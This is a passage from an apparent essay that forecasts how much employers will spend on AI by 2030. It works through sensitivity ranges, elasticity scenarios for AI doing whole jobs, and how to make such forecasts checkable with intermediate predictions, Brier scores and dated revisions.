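| Workers in computer-based jobs | 32 million | 64 million | 112 million | $105 billion | $368 billion | 16% |
| Share whose employer pays | 25% | 45% | 80% | $117 billion | $374 billion | 14% |
| Spending per covered worker | $2,000 | $7,300 | $27,000 | $58 billion | $778 billion | 70% |

The middle values multiply to $210 billion. The two forecast columns change one input and hold the others at their middle values. Combining the ranges in logarithms, as for any product of independent factors, gives this distribution:

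| Chance that spending is lower | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 5% | $44 billion |
| 25% | $110 billion |
| 50% | $210 billion |
| 75% | $400 billion |
| 95% | $1 trillion |

The average is about $330 billion, so a forecaster who quotes one number has to state which statistic it is. The distribution gives roughly a 9% chance that 2030 spending will be below today's $58 billion. If the inputs were perfectly correlated, the range would run from $17 billion to $2.6 trillion.

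The $210 billion is a seventh of the $1.5 trillion that businesses outside China spend on software, and about 0.7% of American GDP. Neither comparison rules it out. The $1 trillion at the top would come from American employers alone and equal two-thirds of that software spending, so much of it would have to come out of payrolls.

Spending per worker is the input most worth researching further. Knowing the exact number of computer-based jobs would narrow the forecast's range only from a factor of 4.7 either way to a factor of 4.2. Halving the uncertainty about spending, on a logarithmic scale, would narrow it to a factor of 2.9. AI bills from a few hundred employers, sorted by the kind of work their staff do, would help more than another study of which jobs AI can affect.

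A second method is a useful check on a forecast, and the National Research Council's chapter recommends looking at a problem in at least two ways. The simplest method is to extend a trend. Armstrong and colleagues describe a test on sales of dishwashers, colour televisions and other appliances in which a straight line had an average error of 18.5%, compared with 43% to 81% for six adoption models. The test is narrow because all the forecasts started from 1961 and looked at most three years ahead.

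For AI, Anthropic would need to grow nearly 80% a year to reach $200 billion of revenue by 2028, or about 30% a year to reach it by 2030. Applied to $58 billion for four years, those rates give $610 billion and $166 billion. Their geometric mean is about $320 billion, roughly 50% above the first method's $210 billion. The growth rates come from a seller's ambitions, which is a reason to leave the forecast at $210 billion. But most recent AI forecasts in Todd's review were too low, which is a reason to think this one is too.

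### If nobody has to use the AI

The forecast assumes that a person uses each subscription. Even if employers paid $27,000 for each of the 112 million workers in the high count, spending would reach only about $3 trillion. AI workers that do a job from start to finish remove that limit, because an employer with a staff of ten could run a thousand of them.

Suppose that by 2030 AI can do a tenth of the 64 million computer-based jobs on its own, for $10,000 a year per job instead of the $100,000 a person costs. Those 6.4 million jobs cost employers $640 billion a year today. How much employers would spend on AI workers depends on the price elasticity of demand.

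| Elasticity | AI workers bought | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20 million | $200 billion |
| −1 | 64 million | $640 billion |
| −2 | 640 million | $6.4 trillion |

One AI worker here is enough AI to do what one person does in a year. The three rows use the same technology, price and jobs, but their results differ 32-fold. Anthropic's sales over the past year implied an elasticity of about −2, though better models probably account for part of that. In the last row, AI workers outnumber the American population almost two to one and spending on them is about a fifth of GDP. Employers would have to find an enormous amount of work that nobody does now and that is worth $10,000 a year per AI worker, and there would have to be enough computing power to do it. The amount of such work and the supply of computing power replace the number of workers as limits on the market, so a forecaster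 would need ranges for both.

The two markets overlap, so their totals should not be added. An employer who gives a job to an AI worker cancels the subscription for the person who used to do it.

### Keeping the forecast checkable

Many old forecasts are worded too vaguely to score. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 with a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check. A forecast of employers' spending on AI falls between the two, because it predicts a number but no official series measures that spending yet. When making such a forecast, the forecaster should name the source that will be used to check it and a substitute in case that source never appears.

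Intermediate predictions let readers check a forecast before 2030. Growing from $58 billion in 2026 to $210 billion in 2030 requires an increase of about 38% a year, which gives $80 billion in 2027, $110 billion in 2028 and $150 billion in 2029. Company accounts can substitute for the missing market data. At that growth rate, Anthropic's 2027 revenue would be about $100 billion if its market share holds, so a forecaster might publish a 70% chance that the company will report more than $90 billion for that year.

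The usual score for such a statement is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if revenue passes $90 billion and 0.49 if it doesn't, so someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.30, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Without the squaring, the expected score would be 0.42 for the honest forecast and 0.30 for claiming certainty, which would reward exaggeration. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, a simple baseline to beat.

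For dollar amounts, the test is whether the published ranges are well calibrated. A single outcome can't show that, so a forecaster needs dozens of dated predictions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* found that simple statistical models gave reasonably well calibrated ranges for some quantities 10 and 25 years ahead. Those models had long runs of past data, which a new market lacks.

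Lerner, Robertson and Goldstein (2015) studied health technology in *Case Studies On Forecasting For Innovative Technologies* and concluded that frequent revisions improve accuracy. Forecasters should date each revision, show which input changed and why, and keep the old version available, marked as replaced. Readers can then tell when a total has risen because the forecaster counted more things rather than because the market grew.

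It also helps to write down in advance what result would make you revise the forecast. Forecasters had expected 100,000 picture telephones in use by 1975 and 3 million by 1985. When sales started slowly in the early 1970s, some people blamed a recession. In the early 1980s AT&T turned the product into a video meeting service for companies, which also mostly failed.
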